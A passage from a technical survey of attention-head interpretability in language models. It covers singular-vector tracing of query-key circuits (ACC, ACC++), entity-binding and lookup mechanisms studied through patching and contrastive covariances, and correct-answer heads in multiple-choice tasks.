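These numbers are only estimates of an earlier head's effect on the score. Suppose two slices have equal strength, but the key projects 10 units onto the first and 1 unit onto the second. If one earlier head writes a unit into the query along the first direction and another writes a unit along the second, the formula gives them equal credit, although removing the first head's output would lower the score ten times as much as removing the second's.

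Franco and Crovella ran the trace on 256 prompts, starting from the three name movers. At each step they kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied at least 70% of the total contribution, then repeated the process from those heads. They followed a head only where it gave more than half its attention to one token, and ignored attention to the first token, the default target of idle heads. They also left out MLP layers.

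With all 64 slices, many earlier heads seemed to contribute to the query of name mover 10.0, and the S-inhibition heads did not stand out. After discarding the noisy slices, S-inhibition head 8.6 did stand out. For name mover 9.9, the kept slices also highlighted S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9.

### What the trace recovered and added

The trace broadly matched Wang and colleagues' circuit in which heads connect and at which tokens. When Franco and Crovella kept only connections that occurred more than 170 times over the 256 prompts, 21 heads remained. Eleven were among the 16 heads of the original circuit that a trace from the name movers could reach, giving a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. These figures are somewhat inflated if the 11 include the three name movers, since the trace starts from them. Excluding those three, the trace would have found 18 heads, including 8 of the 13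 other reachable heads in the original circuit.

Some of the other heads may be real parts of the computation that patching missed. One candidate is head 2.8, which attends to the verb ("gave") and feeds into 4.11 and 8.6. The trace also showed the circuit's redundancy as a lattice of connections between S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the three name movers.

On the key side, the trace showed that important features of "Mary" arrive very early in the model. Patching had not identified which heads supply them. Franco and Crovella then took the 12 slices that head 9.9 used most often and measured how much of each token's residual stream lay along the slices' key-side directions. This measurement cleanly separated names from other words, but a signal that distinguishes names from other words cannot by itself favour "Mary" over "John".

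To test individual connections, Franco and Crovella took the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the kept directions and either subtracted it or added a second copy. The edits were small; when applied only to the later head's input, they generally left its cosine similarity with the original above 0.999 and typically changed its length by less than 1%. For almost every connection tested, subtracting this part lowered the logit difference, and adding a second copy raised it. Editing stronger connections generally had larger effects.

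In one exception, subtracting signals from the query of name mover 9.6 lowered its attention score as expected but improved the model's performance. A signal can therefore help cause a head's attention without helping the model answer, and tracing attention alone would not reveal this.

### Relative attention

The 2024 method explains a head's raw score at the token it attends to. A slice that raises every token's score equally can therefore appear important, even though the softmax cancels its effect. The method also keeps only positive contributions at the attended token, so it would miss a slice that only lowers a competing token's score.

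Franco and Crovella (2025) restated the problem in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. To find attention-causal communication (ACC), they looked for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace.

To solve this approximately, Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a conference poster on the method, replace the score with relative attention. This is the score at one key position minus the average score at all the others:

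$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1} \sum_{j' \neq j} s_{ij'}$$

Relative attention cancels anything that adds the same amount to every score. It is also linear in the scores, so it still splits into slices and then into contributions from earlier components. If a token gets more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention must be positive. This is because its exponentiated score is above the average exponentiated score of the other tokens, which is never less than the exponential of their average score.

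But relative attention does not isolate the choice between the two names. The Mary-and-John prompt has 14 tokens, so relative attention compares the score of "Mary" with the average of the other 13. Suppose one slice adds 3 to the score of "Mary", 3 to the score of each of the two mentions of "John", and nothing to the rest. It contributes $3 - 6/13 \approx 2.5$ to the relative attention on "Mary", although it does not raise the score of "Mary" relative to "John". Measuring the choice between the names requires comparing "Mary" with "John" alone.

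ACC keeps the smallest set of slices whose contributions add up to the relative attention. Within those slices, it then keeps the smallest set of earlier components whose contributions also add up to it. On indirect-object prompts and other tasks, the resulting circuits matched previously identified circuits about as well as circuits from existing methods did. Editing the signals on indirect-object prompts changed the model's performance while barely changing the residual stream.

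The indirect-object traces also contained what Franco and Crovella call control signals, which direct a head's attention to the first token when the head has no information to move. They found these signals on the key side in GPT-2 and on the query side in Gemma-2 2B.

### Smaller circuits for single prompts

ACC selects directions and components separately, so it can include combinations that do nothing. If it selects two directions and two heads, it counts both heads as writing along both directions, even if each writes along only one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, February 2026) introduced ACC++, which instead treats each component-direction pair as a separate candidate signal.

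ACC++ also works with the actual attention weight rather than a linear substitute. It scores each candidate with Integrated Gradients, which estimates an input's effect by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input. It then removes the highest-scoring candidates one by one, recalculating the softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Because the softmax includes every competing token, a signal that only lowers the score of "John" can count as a cause of attention to "Mary".

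The traces became much smaller:

| Model | Connections per indirect-object prompt, ACC | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |

Most of the remaining signals used a single singular direction. ACC++ selects signals whose removal from the calculation reduces the head's attention, so removing them must have that effect. Their effect on the model's answer is more informative, and Franco and colleagues found that ablating subsets of these signals often affected the answer.

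A short list can also omit real causes. If three signals contribute equally and removing two is enough to cross the threshold, the third does not appear in the trace. The threshold comes from a rule of thumb based on the distribution of attention weights for each model and dataset.

### Different signals for ABBA and BABA prompts

Because ACC++ traces one prompt at a time, Franco and colleagues could compare circuits between prompts. They measured the proportion of signals that two circuits did not share, and grouped similar circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into one group for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, with no clear further division among the 15 sentence templates. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small groups that corresponded to the prompts' wording. The importance of name order in GPT-2 small may therefore not carry over to other models.

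The most important difference between the ABBA and BABA circuits in GPT-2 small was at name mover head 9.9. Its query signals in a typical circuit of each type pointed in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity was negative).

Franco and colleagues traced a BABA prompt in which Jack and Kelly go to a garden and Jack gives someone a basketball. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that an automatic labelling method described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", where it matches the key at "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt, the answer is the first of the two names, and the head relies on vaguer signals for parallel or repeated structure.

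This is close to the dictionary accounts from Ge and colleagues and Kissane and colleagues, who studied the same path from head 8.6 to head 9.9. Franco and colleagues describe 8.6 as suppressing "Jack", but a match with the key at "Kelly" would raise the score of "Kelly", like the boost Kissane and colleagues found on BABA prompts. The label "second item" leaves open whether the signal depends on the order of the names or on the word "and".

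The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components for the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so some signals were language-specific. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 for syntactic distance and 0.88 for genetic distance, but these figures are based on only six language pairs.

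### Whether singular vectors match features

All of these traces assume that a singular vector corresponds to something the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (February 2026), using a toy model whose features they could observe directly. The model learned to represent 20 features in 10 dimensions while an attention head learned to attend when feature A was in the query token and feature B was in the key token. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value. The query-side singular vector for that value lined up with A, and the key-side vector with B.

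They also proved a version of this result. Let $x$ be the query feature that the head should detect, let $X$ contain all the features that query tokens can have as its columns, and define $y$ and $Y$ in the same way for keys. After training,

$$u \propto (XX^\top)^{-1} x \qquad v \propto (YY^\top)^{-1} y$$

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ are multiples of the identity matrix and the alignment is exact. Otherwise, the singular vectors tilt away from directions crowded with other features. To test this effect, Franco and colleagues made the toy features as uneven as they estimated GPT-2's features to be, using sparse autoencoder directions as a proxy for GPT-2's real features. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, even when the unevenness was near the top of the estimated range.

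The alignment also held when the head had to detect 20 feature pairs at once. Singular vectors have to be at right angles to each other, and the features the head used also moved towards right angles during training.

In that experiment, however, every pair had a different target strength. If two pairs have equal strength, SVD cannot determine which directions to return, because

$$u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1+u_2)(v_1+v_2)^\top + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1-u_2)(v_1-v_2)^\top$$

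The right-hand side is an equally valid decomposition, but each of its directions mixes two features. Two strengths are unlikely to be exactly equal in a trained model, but when they are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can still rotate the directions.

Nobody can observe the true features of a real model directly, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a few features cause a head's attention and each lies along a singular vector, a few slices should account for most of the relative attention. They measured this with

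$$\frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k |c_k|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k c_k^2}$$

where $c_k$ is the contribution of slice $k$ to relative attention and $n$ is the number of slices. The result is 1 if all the contributions are the same size and $1/n$ if only one is non-zero.

Across the released training checkpoints of Pythia-160M, the number of slices needed to account for the relative attention fell for the heads in the indirect-object circuit. One to four slices were typically enough, though some heads remained less sparse. The drop disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so it depends on the particular directions and cannot be explained by a few large singular values. In some heads, the slices with the smallest singular values even contributed the most.

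This is good evidence that training concentrates a head's attention decisions in a few singular directions. It is weaker evidence that each direction represents one feature, because two features that always occur together could share a direction and still give a sparse result.

### Compared with dictionary features

An SVD trace requires only one forward pass and no trained dictionary. With all 64 slices included, it reproduces the score exactly, whereas feature pairs leave error terms unexplained. However, each head has its own singular directions, while one dictionary feature can be followed through many heads. ACC++ can show that an MLP layer wrote a signal, but not what caused the layer to write it.

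The directions also come without labels. ACC++ adds them by giving a language model the texts where a signal is strongest, asking for a short description, and then testing it. The descriptions' median accuracy was 0.70 in GPT-2 small, 0.65 in Pythia-160M and 0.60 in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features in an earlier study. A signal counts as interpretable if its description fits its strongest texts significantly more often than random ones, so a vague description can pass. By this statistical test, 63%, 50% and 31% of signals in the three models were interpretable. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses a similar procedure to label singular vectors without tracing a prompt first, treating each vector and its negative as separate features.

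No study appears to have checked whether SVD and dictionaries find the same signals. The two 2026 studies use dictionaries only to benchmark labels and estimate how unevenly features are spread. The similar accounts of the path from head 8.6 to head 9.9 are encouraging, but different directions can have similar descriptions. A direct check would be to pass Kissane and colleagues' "and" features through head 8.6 and measure how much of the result lies along the singular directions that ACC++ selects in head 9.9.

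## Entity lookup: finding the item bound to a name

A model given the prompt "Ann holds the coin, Tom holds the lamp and Sue holds the cup. The object that Tom holds is the" should continue with "lamp". Swapping "coin" and "lamp" would change the answer without changing which words occur in the prompt, so the model needs a record of which object goes with which person, not just of which people and objects occur. Researchers call this binding. The record has to be in the activations, because the training text doesn't determine what Tom holds in this prompt.

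A head at the final "the" could find "lamp" in several ways. The key at "lamp" might contain "second object", "held by Tom", or an arbitrary tag that "Tom" also carries. Patching studies from 2023 to 2025 found evidence for more than one of these, but mostly did not examine the queries and keys of individual heads. Lee and colleagues examined them by comparing query-key pairs that share a chosen property with pairs that do not.

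### A tag shared by the name and the item

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested the idea of a shared tag in LLaMA-30B. A typical text says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. Their hypothesis is that the model gives each pair a tag, called a binding ID, and adds a vector for it to the activations of both members. For a country $a$ in pair $k$, this means

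$$\text{activation} \approx f(a) + b_k$$

and the names have a similar set of vectors. Averaging over 500 texts gives an estimate of the difference $b_1 - b_0$. Feng and Steinhardt added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange their tags.

The model then answered as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, and accuracy on the original question fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the names' tags instead had the same effect. Exchanging both sets of tags brought accuracy back to at least 97%, as expected if the lookup depends only on whether the two tags in a pair match. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

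The binding vectors also transferred between tasks. On a version with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, vectors estimated from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own vectors. When two pairs received vectors that were close together, the model confused the pairs. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that some attention heads compare binding vectors, since an attention score could measure this closeness, but they did not look for such heads. They also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism.

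Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) investigated what the tag encodes in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. They used prompts that list seven boxes and their contents, and analysed the activations of the box labels with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one direction tracked the order of the boxes. Moving the first box's activation one step along this direction tended to make the model answer with the second box's contents, two steps with the third's, and so on. The steps sometimes repeated or skipped an item, which suggests that the model represents order on a continuous scale.

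Another of Feng and Steinhardt's results is compatible with an order label. After the model had computed the names' activations, they altered the rotary position embeddings so that the two names appeared to have exchanged places, and the answers hardly changed. This rules out a tag that depends on the token's current position, but an order label such as "second pair" could already have been stored in the activations and so be unaffected.

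### Heads that pass on a position

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, searched Llama-7B for the heads that do the lookup. Their prompts also list seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". The object comes before the box label in the list but after it in the question, so the model can't find an identical phrase and copy what followed.

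Path patching on 300 examples led to a circuit of 72 heads in four groups:

| Group | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | first mention of the queried box | collect information from that box's clause |
| Position detectors | the box label in the question | find the position of the right object |
| Position transmitters | last token | bring this position to the last token |
| Value fetchers | last token | attend to the object and copy it |

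With every other head mean-ablated, the circuit got 66% of prompts right, the same as the full model. Random circuits of the same size got almost none right.

Prakash and colleagues tested what each group of heads carries by designing pairs of prompts in which different kinds of information predict different answers. In one pair, the original prompt asks about the first of three boxes, while the alternative prompt has different boxes and objects and asks about the third. If a head carries the position of the correct object, patching it from the alternative prompt should make the model name the third object in the *original* list. The researchers trained a mask to select the heads that together produced this effect, and it selected about 70% of the position detectors and 71% of the position transmitters. The value fetchers instead carried the object itself. The roles of the structure readers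 are less certain, because they responded to none of the three properties tested and were labelled from their attention patterns.

In this account, the transmitters write a position into the value fetchers' queries, and the value fetchers attend to the object at that position. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes the match in more detail. The model copies an order label to both the token where the lookup happens (the pointer) and the token that holds the answer (the address). The two copies match in a head's QK circuit, and the head's OV circuit then copies the answer to the token where the lookup happens.

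### Three ways to find the item

Position explained lookup well in short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested it on lists of 20 groups and compared it with two alternatives. A lexical mechanism finds the item through the identity of the name in the question. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer token itself, which an earlier step has found.

Their experiments replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a second prompt. Suppose the original list is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. The second list is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Ann. After the patch, each mechanism predicts a different answer from the original list:

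| Mechanism | Information patched in | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pie | pie |

In Gemma-2-2B, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group in the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to a group in the middle. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups. The pattern was similar across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

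The question determined which of the other mechanisms compensated. For "What does Ann love?", a lexical match is possible because the model can store "Ann" at "ale" while reading the list. For "Who loves ale?", the model relied more on the reflexive mechanism because it cannot store "ale" at "Ann", which comes earlier.

A reflexive pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore patched from prompts whose answer, such as "cod", did not occur in the original list. Patching at the layer just before retrieval did not make the model output "cod", as would be expected if the patch contained a pointer, because the list had no "cod" to point to. Patching one layer later did make the model output "cod".

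They then fitted a simple model of how the mechanisms combine. If the patch points to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ through the three mechanisms, the logit for the item in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_P\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_L[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_R[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

In this model, position contributes a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list, and the other two mechanisms each favour a single group. The model's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the language model's real output, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that used only position and put all the probability on one group scored 0.44, worse than spreading the probability evenly over all groups (0.50).

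The gap between 0.95 and 0.44 understates how much position explains, because much of it comes from treating position as exact. Position alone, modelled with the bell curve, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. The patches also deliberately make the three mechanisms point to different items. On an ordinary prompt they all point to the same item, so an imprecise position signal and a precise lexical match reinforce each other.

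Patching the whole residual stream shows what the last token carries, but not which heads use it or what they compare it with.

### How contrastive covariances work

Lee and colleagues wanted to find the part of a head's queries and keys that responds to one chosen property. They begin with a query $q$ and two keys. The property matches the query in $k^+$ but not in $k^-$, while everything else is, as far as possible, the same. Over many such examples, they average the outer products of queries and keys and take the difference:

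$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\!\left[q\,(k^+)^\top\right] - \mathbb{E}\!\left[q\,(k^-)^\top\right]$$

They call this difference a contrastive covariance, although they do not subtract the average query and key first, as a true covariance would.

An invented head with three-dimensional queries and keys shows what cancels. The first coordinate is +1 or −1 for the property of interest, the second is +1 or −1 at random for an unrelated property, and the third is always 3. When the first coordinates match, their product averages 1, and when they differ, it averages −1. The unrelated property averages zero in both cases, and the constant contributes 9 in both. The difference is therefore

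$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which isolates the first coordinate. As in a comparison between two key positions, anything that contributes equally to both sides disappears.

Lee and colleagues then take the singular value decomposition $\Delta C = \sum_r \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top$ and keep the fewest directions that account for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. The number of directions kept is their estimate of the property's rank, the number of dimensions it occupies. The kept vectors $u_r$ span the property's subspace in the queries, and the kept $v_r$ span it in the keys.

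A large singular value does not guarantee a large effect on attention. The average increase in the unscaled attention score from matching the property is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \cdot k^+] - \mathbb{E}[q \cdot k^-] = \sum_r \sigma_r\, (u_r \cdot v_r)$$

so a pair of directions raises the score only to the extent that $u_r$ and $v_r$ point the same way. If they are at right angles, the queries and keys vary together but the dot product ignores it. The method therefore needs a separate test of whether the directions it finds influence attention.

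### A head whose features are known

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on single attention heads they had trained. Each example contains 16 items, and each item is a 32-dimensional vector that mixes two hidden codes, a class label and noise. The head receives a query containing the two codes of one item, represented along different directions. It must find the matching item and report its label. In one version the codes consist of +1s and −1s, and in the other they are continuous.

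The method found the right rank for both codes when the head had enough dimensions to hold them separately. For a code made of three binary values, the projected queries and keys clustered at the eight corners of a cube, with matching queries and keys at the same corner. To test the subspaces, the researchers swapped two items' key coordinates within them and left the rest of each key unchanged. Swapping both codes moved all the attention from the original item to the other, while swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

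When the two codes needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions, and the estimated ranks were wrong. Even when the head had enough dimensions, the method returned a continuous code as one feature because the researchers had defined it that way, although the code's values were independent of each other and the head compared them separately.

### Categories in a list

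Lee and colleagues then studied Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct, starting with "filter heads". Given a list of items followed by a category, such as fruits, these heads attend to the items in that category. They used 2,000 prompts to choose the three heads that most favoured the right items. They took the matching keys from items in the requested category and the non-matching keys from the other items.

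In Llama, each of the five categories tested (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) had rank one. Queries and keys for the same category lined up when projected onto the five directions together. Swapping the key coordinates of two items in this five-dimensional subspace moved attention from one category to another much more effectively than swapping them in a random subspace. But some attention did not move, so the heads also respond to something else.

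The intervention is better evidence that these directions matter than the rank of one, which could result from how the contrast is constructed. If every query in a contrast is for fruits, the queries differ little in any way that relates to the keys. $\Delta C$ is then close to the outer product of the average query and the difference between the average fruit key and the average non-fruit key, and an outer product of two vectors always has rank one.

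### Order and identity in binding heads

Lee and colleagues studied binding with 3,000 prompts that each placed nine items in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them, as in "Which box is the jam in?". They selected the nine heads in Llama that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The queries came from the last token and the keys from the box labels.

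They looked for two of the properties that Gur-Arieh and colleagues identified. For order, the matching key is the box in the same place in the list as the queried item, and the non-matching keys are the other boxes. The queried item stays the same in every prompt while its place changes. For the lexical property, they copied each prompt and replaced the queried item in both the list and the question, so that "jam" became "pen". The matching key is the box that holds the jam, and the non-matching key is the corresponding box in the copy, which holds the pen. Both boxes have the same place in the list, so the effect of order cancels out.

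The order subspace usually had rank two or three, and the lexical subspace rank nine or ten. These ranks stopped growing once there were enough items. In both subspaces, the queries and keys for the same place or the same item aligned.

The low rank of the order subspace may help explain why position becomes unreliable in long lists. If the head treated each of nine places as a separate label, the labels could need up to eight dimensions. In two or three dimensions, neighbouring places are more likely to have similar directions, so a query for the fifth box would partly match the fourth and sixth. Lee and colleagues did not test this, but it fits the bell curve that Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured and the confusion between nearby tags that Feng and Steinhardt found.

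A lexical match can then single out the correct box. Suppose order adds 4.0 to the correct box's score and 3.5 to each neighbour's, and the other boxes get negligible weight. The correct box gets an attention weight of about 0.45. If a lexical match adds 2.5 to its score alone, the weight rises to about 0.91.

On 1,000 test prompts, Lee and colleagues exchanged the key coordinates of the correct box with those of a randomly chosen box. Exchanging the coordinates in either subspace moved some of the attention to the other box, and exchanging them in both moved most of it. Exchanges in random subspaces of the same ranks had a negligible effect. The order contrast always queried the same item, jam, so the order subspace could have included a direction specific to jam. The test prompts for this subspace asked about other items, for which such a direction would not help.

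These tests measured attention, not the model's answers.

### How much of the score the two properties explain

The same subspaces can divide an attention score into parts. Lee and colleagues project the query onto the order subspace, then project what remains onto the lexical subspace:

$$q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{lex}} + q_{\text{rest}}$$

Each part's dot product with a key is its contribution to the score at that position, and the three contributions add up exactly to the score. If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards order because order comes first.

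They show this division for one head on one prompt and do not report an average share across heads or prompts. In the example, the lexical part contributes more than the order part, though its subspace also has more dimensions. Part of the scores remains unexplained. The order part also raises the score of one wrong box, Box B, and the lexical part raises the score of another, Box A. The final attention pattern could hide such errors.

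Another limitation is that the division splits only the query, so the order part includes the product of $q_{\text{order}}$ with everything in the key that lies along the same directions, even if that content has nothing to do with order.

### Shifting the query as well as the keys

Lee and colleagues intervened only on the keys. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) intervened on both the queries and the keys, using a harder task. Their prompts put objects in three boxes, swap the contents of two of them, and ask what one box contains. They found that the models mostly keep the original bindings and apply the swap only when answering the question.

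They used path patching and attention patching to identify a group of heads that selects which box to read from. For each binding ID, they averaged these heads' queries and keys over 100 prompts with varied words, then used the differences between the averages to shift a query or key from one ID to another. If a head matches IDs, shifting only the query or only the keys should redirect its attention. Shifting the query and the original item's keys together should keep its attention on that item, because their IDs still match.

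| Shift | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.17 |
| Query | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 0.98 |

The numbers are changes in the log attention ratio, and positive values mean a shift towards the other ID. Gemma-2-9B behaves as matching predicts. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the query has no more effect than shifting it in a random direction, and shifting both the query and the keys does not cancel the effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that the Llama models they tested rely more on binding information in the keys.

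This is a complication for the binding subspaces, since Lee and colleagues studied the same Llama model. However, their order subspace suggests that the queries in their nine heads do carry order information. If the queries did not vary with order, $\Delta C$ would have rank one, for the same reason as in the category contrasts, but it usually had rank two or three. This does not show that the heads use that information to direct attention. The two studies also used different heads and tasks, and Oh and Demberg note that average differences would underestimate a signal that is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces. Exchanging order coordinates in the queries of Lee and colleagues' nine heads would test directly whether order information in the queries directs attention.

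Oh and Demberg also found that attention can move without affecting the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, shifting only the keys at the box labels redirected attention almost as much as shifting the box and object keys together, but barely changed the logits. Shifting the keys at the objects changed both attention and the logits.

### Properties the experimenter has to name

All these methods depend on choices that the experimenter makes in advance, but in different ways.

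| Method | Chosen in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding vectors (Feng and Steinhardt) | a number for each pair | vectors that exchange bindings |
| Trained masks (Prakash and colleagues) | prompts that separate object, box label and position | heads that carry each property |
| Last-token patching (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | three mechanisms with different predictions | how far each one determines the answer |
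| Contrastive covariances (Lee and colleagues) | a property that keys either match or do not | subspaces in one head's queries and keys |

Contrastive covariances show where a match happens more specifically than the patching methods do, but they are no better at discovering properties nobody has thought of, a limitation Lee and colleagues acknowledge. SAE-based QK attributions avoid this limitation but need a trained dictionary. With contrastive covariances, an unexplained part of the score indicates that a contrast has missed something, but doesn't identify what it missed.

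Lee and colleagues did not look for the reflexive mechanism. This probably matters little on their prompts, which name the item first and ask for the box, so the answer comes last in its group. In that case, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' model still scored 0.92 without the mechanism. Questions that ask for the item in a given box would be a harder test.

### Whether the subspaces fit the patching accounts

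The binding subspaces mostly support the later patching accounts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inferred positional and lexical mechanisms from the model's answers, and Lee and colleagues found that positional and lexical information both direct attention within single heads. This finding also supports Feng and Steinhardt's guess that heads compare binding information, and the pointer-and-address account of how they compare it.

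However, if a binding ID were a single abstract tag, it would need only one kind of match, but these heads match on both order and the item's identity, in subspaces of different sizes. Position alone, as in the circuit that Prakash and colleagues found, also does not fully explain how these heads match. That circuit may still be correct for Llama-7B, since the two studies used different models and Prakash and colleagues' tests for position did not measure a lexical match in the value fetchers' keys.

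A lexical match conflicts more directly with one part of Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis. They proposed that the activation at an attribute affects the lookup only through the attribute itself and its binding ID, whereas a lexical match requires the key at a box to also contain the item in that box. But most of their evidence came from lists of two pairs, which an order label can easily distinguish, while Lee and colleagues used lists of nine. The conflict is therefore about whether the hypothesis extends to longer lists, where neighbouring order labels are harder to tell apart.

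## Entity lookup: attending to the item marked as relevant

A question about what Tom holds includes the name to look up, and the binding heads that Lee and colleagues studied match on an item's identity and its place in the list. A multiple-choice question has no such name, and the final "Answer: (" doesn't indicate which option to look for, so the model has to work out which option is right and then find its letter.

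### Correct-letter heads in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, investigated how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla finds the letter of the correct answer in MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style multiple-choice questions. Giving the correct letter is a separate skill from identifying the correct answer's text. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give the letter, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the options. The larger model scored 68% on letters and 65% on text.

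On six topics that Chinchilla does well on, the researchers measured how much each head and MLP layer directly added to the correct letter's logit, relative to the other letters. Thirty-two heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Some of these heads attended about equally to all the letters, and others mostly to one fixed letter. The researchers focused on what they called correct-letter heads, which attended from the final token to the correct option's letter and copied it.

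The key at that letter cannot encode whether its option is right, because the letter comes before the option's text and the model processes text from left to right. At most, it can encode that an earlier option was right. Most of the information therefore has to come from the query. Using path patching, the researchers traced it to heads they call content gatherers, most notably head 18 in layer 24, which attend from the final token to the end of the right option's text. In this account, a content gatherer finds the right text, and a correct-letter head then finds its letter.

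To see what the correct-letter heads match on, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into an average ($\bar q$, $\bar k$) and a departure from that average ($\delta_q$, $\delta_k$):

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \delta_q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \delta_k + \delta_q \cdot \delta_k$$

The terms with $\bar k$ are the same at every letter, so they cannot favour one letter over another. Only $\delta_q \cdot \delta_k$ varied with the right answer, so the query must specify which letter to find. If every query instead matched the same "correct letter" property in the keys, $\bar q \cdot \delta_k$ would pick out the right letter.

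Three dimensions were enough to reproduce the heads' effect. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the matching corners, though less cleanly. Any four cluster centres fit in three dimensions once their average is subtracted, so we learn little from the number of dimensions. The tetrahedron is more informative, because the letters would lie along a line if the heads represented them on a simple scale from first to last.

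The researchers guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item". Changing the separators between options made no significant difference, which fits this guess. But when the labels were random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Chinchilla did badly with digits as labels, and these heads did not seem to contribute. Place in the list therefore explains part of what the dimensions encode, and the rest seems specific to the labels A, B, C and D.

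Lieberum and colleagues speculated that content gatherers attend to the right text because their query is a compressed version of the question and matches whichever option resembles it, but they did not test this. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that their study covers one task and one closed model. Like their study, it reports that important heads have diverse roles and that some always promote the same letter.

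### "Correct answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues used QK attributions to examine how a model chooses an option in a multiple-choice question. Their prompt was a question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. They expected the model to copy "B" forward to "1945", where a "correct answer" feature would also become active. A head at the end of the prompt would then attend to that position because of this feature and copy the "B".

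The attributions supported the main part of this hypothesis. "Correct answer" features on the key side interacted with two things on the query side: the bias, and features indicating that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. If $c$ is the "correct answer" feature and the sum covers the multiple-choice features, these pairs contribute

$$\Big(b + \sum_m f_m(x_i)\, d_m\Big)^{\!\top} W d_c \;\big[f_c(x_j) - f_c(x_{j'})\big]$$

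to the difference in score between options $j$ and $j'$. The part outside the square brackets is the same for every option, so the query determines only how strongly the head prefers the option marked as correct. The key determines which option that is. Because of the bias, the head leans towards correct answers even when the text contains no multiple-choice question.

This result concerns different tokens from the Chinchilla one, where the query specifies the letter, so the two are not as opposed as they look. The correct-letter heads attend to letters, whose keys cannot yet contain information about whether the option is right, while the Haiku heads attend to tokens associated with the option's content, whose keys can. The Haiku heads are therefore more like content gatherers. They suggest another answer to the question about Chinchilla, which is that a content gatherer might attend to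 a general mark of correctness instead of comparing the options with the question, though nobody has checked this in Chinchilla.

To test the match, Kamath and colleagues lowered the "correct answer" features in the keys at option B and raised them at option A or C. The model's answer changed, which is good evidence that these features help choose the option. They steered the tokens from the start of one option's text to the start of the next, including the line break and the next letter, so the test does not show which of these tokens mattered most.

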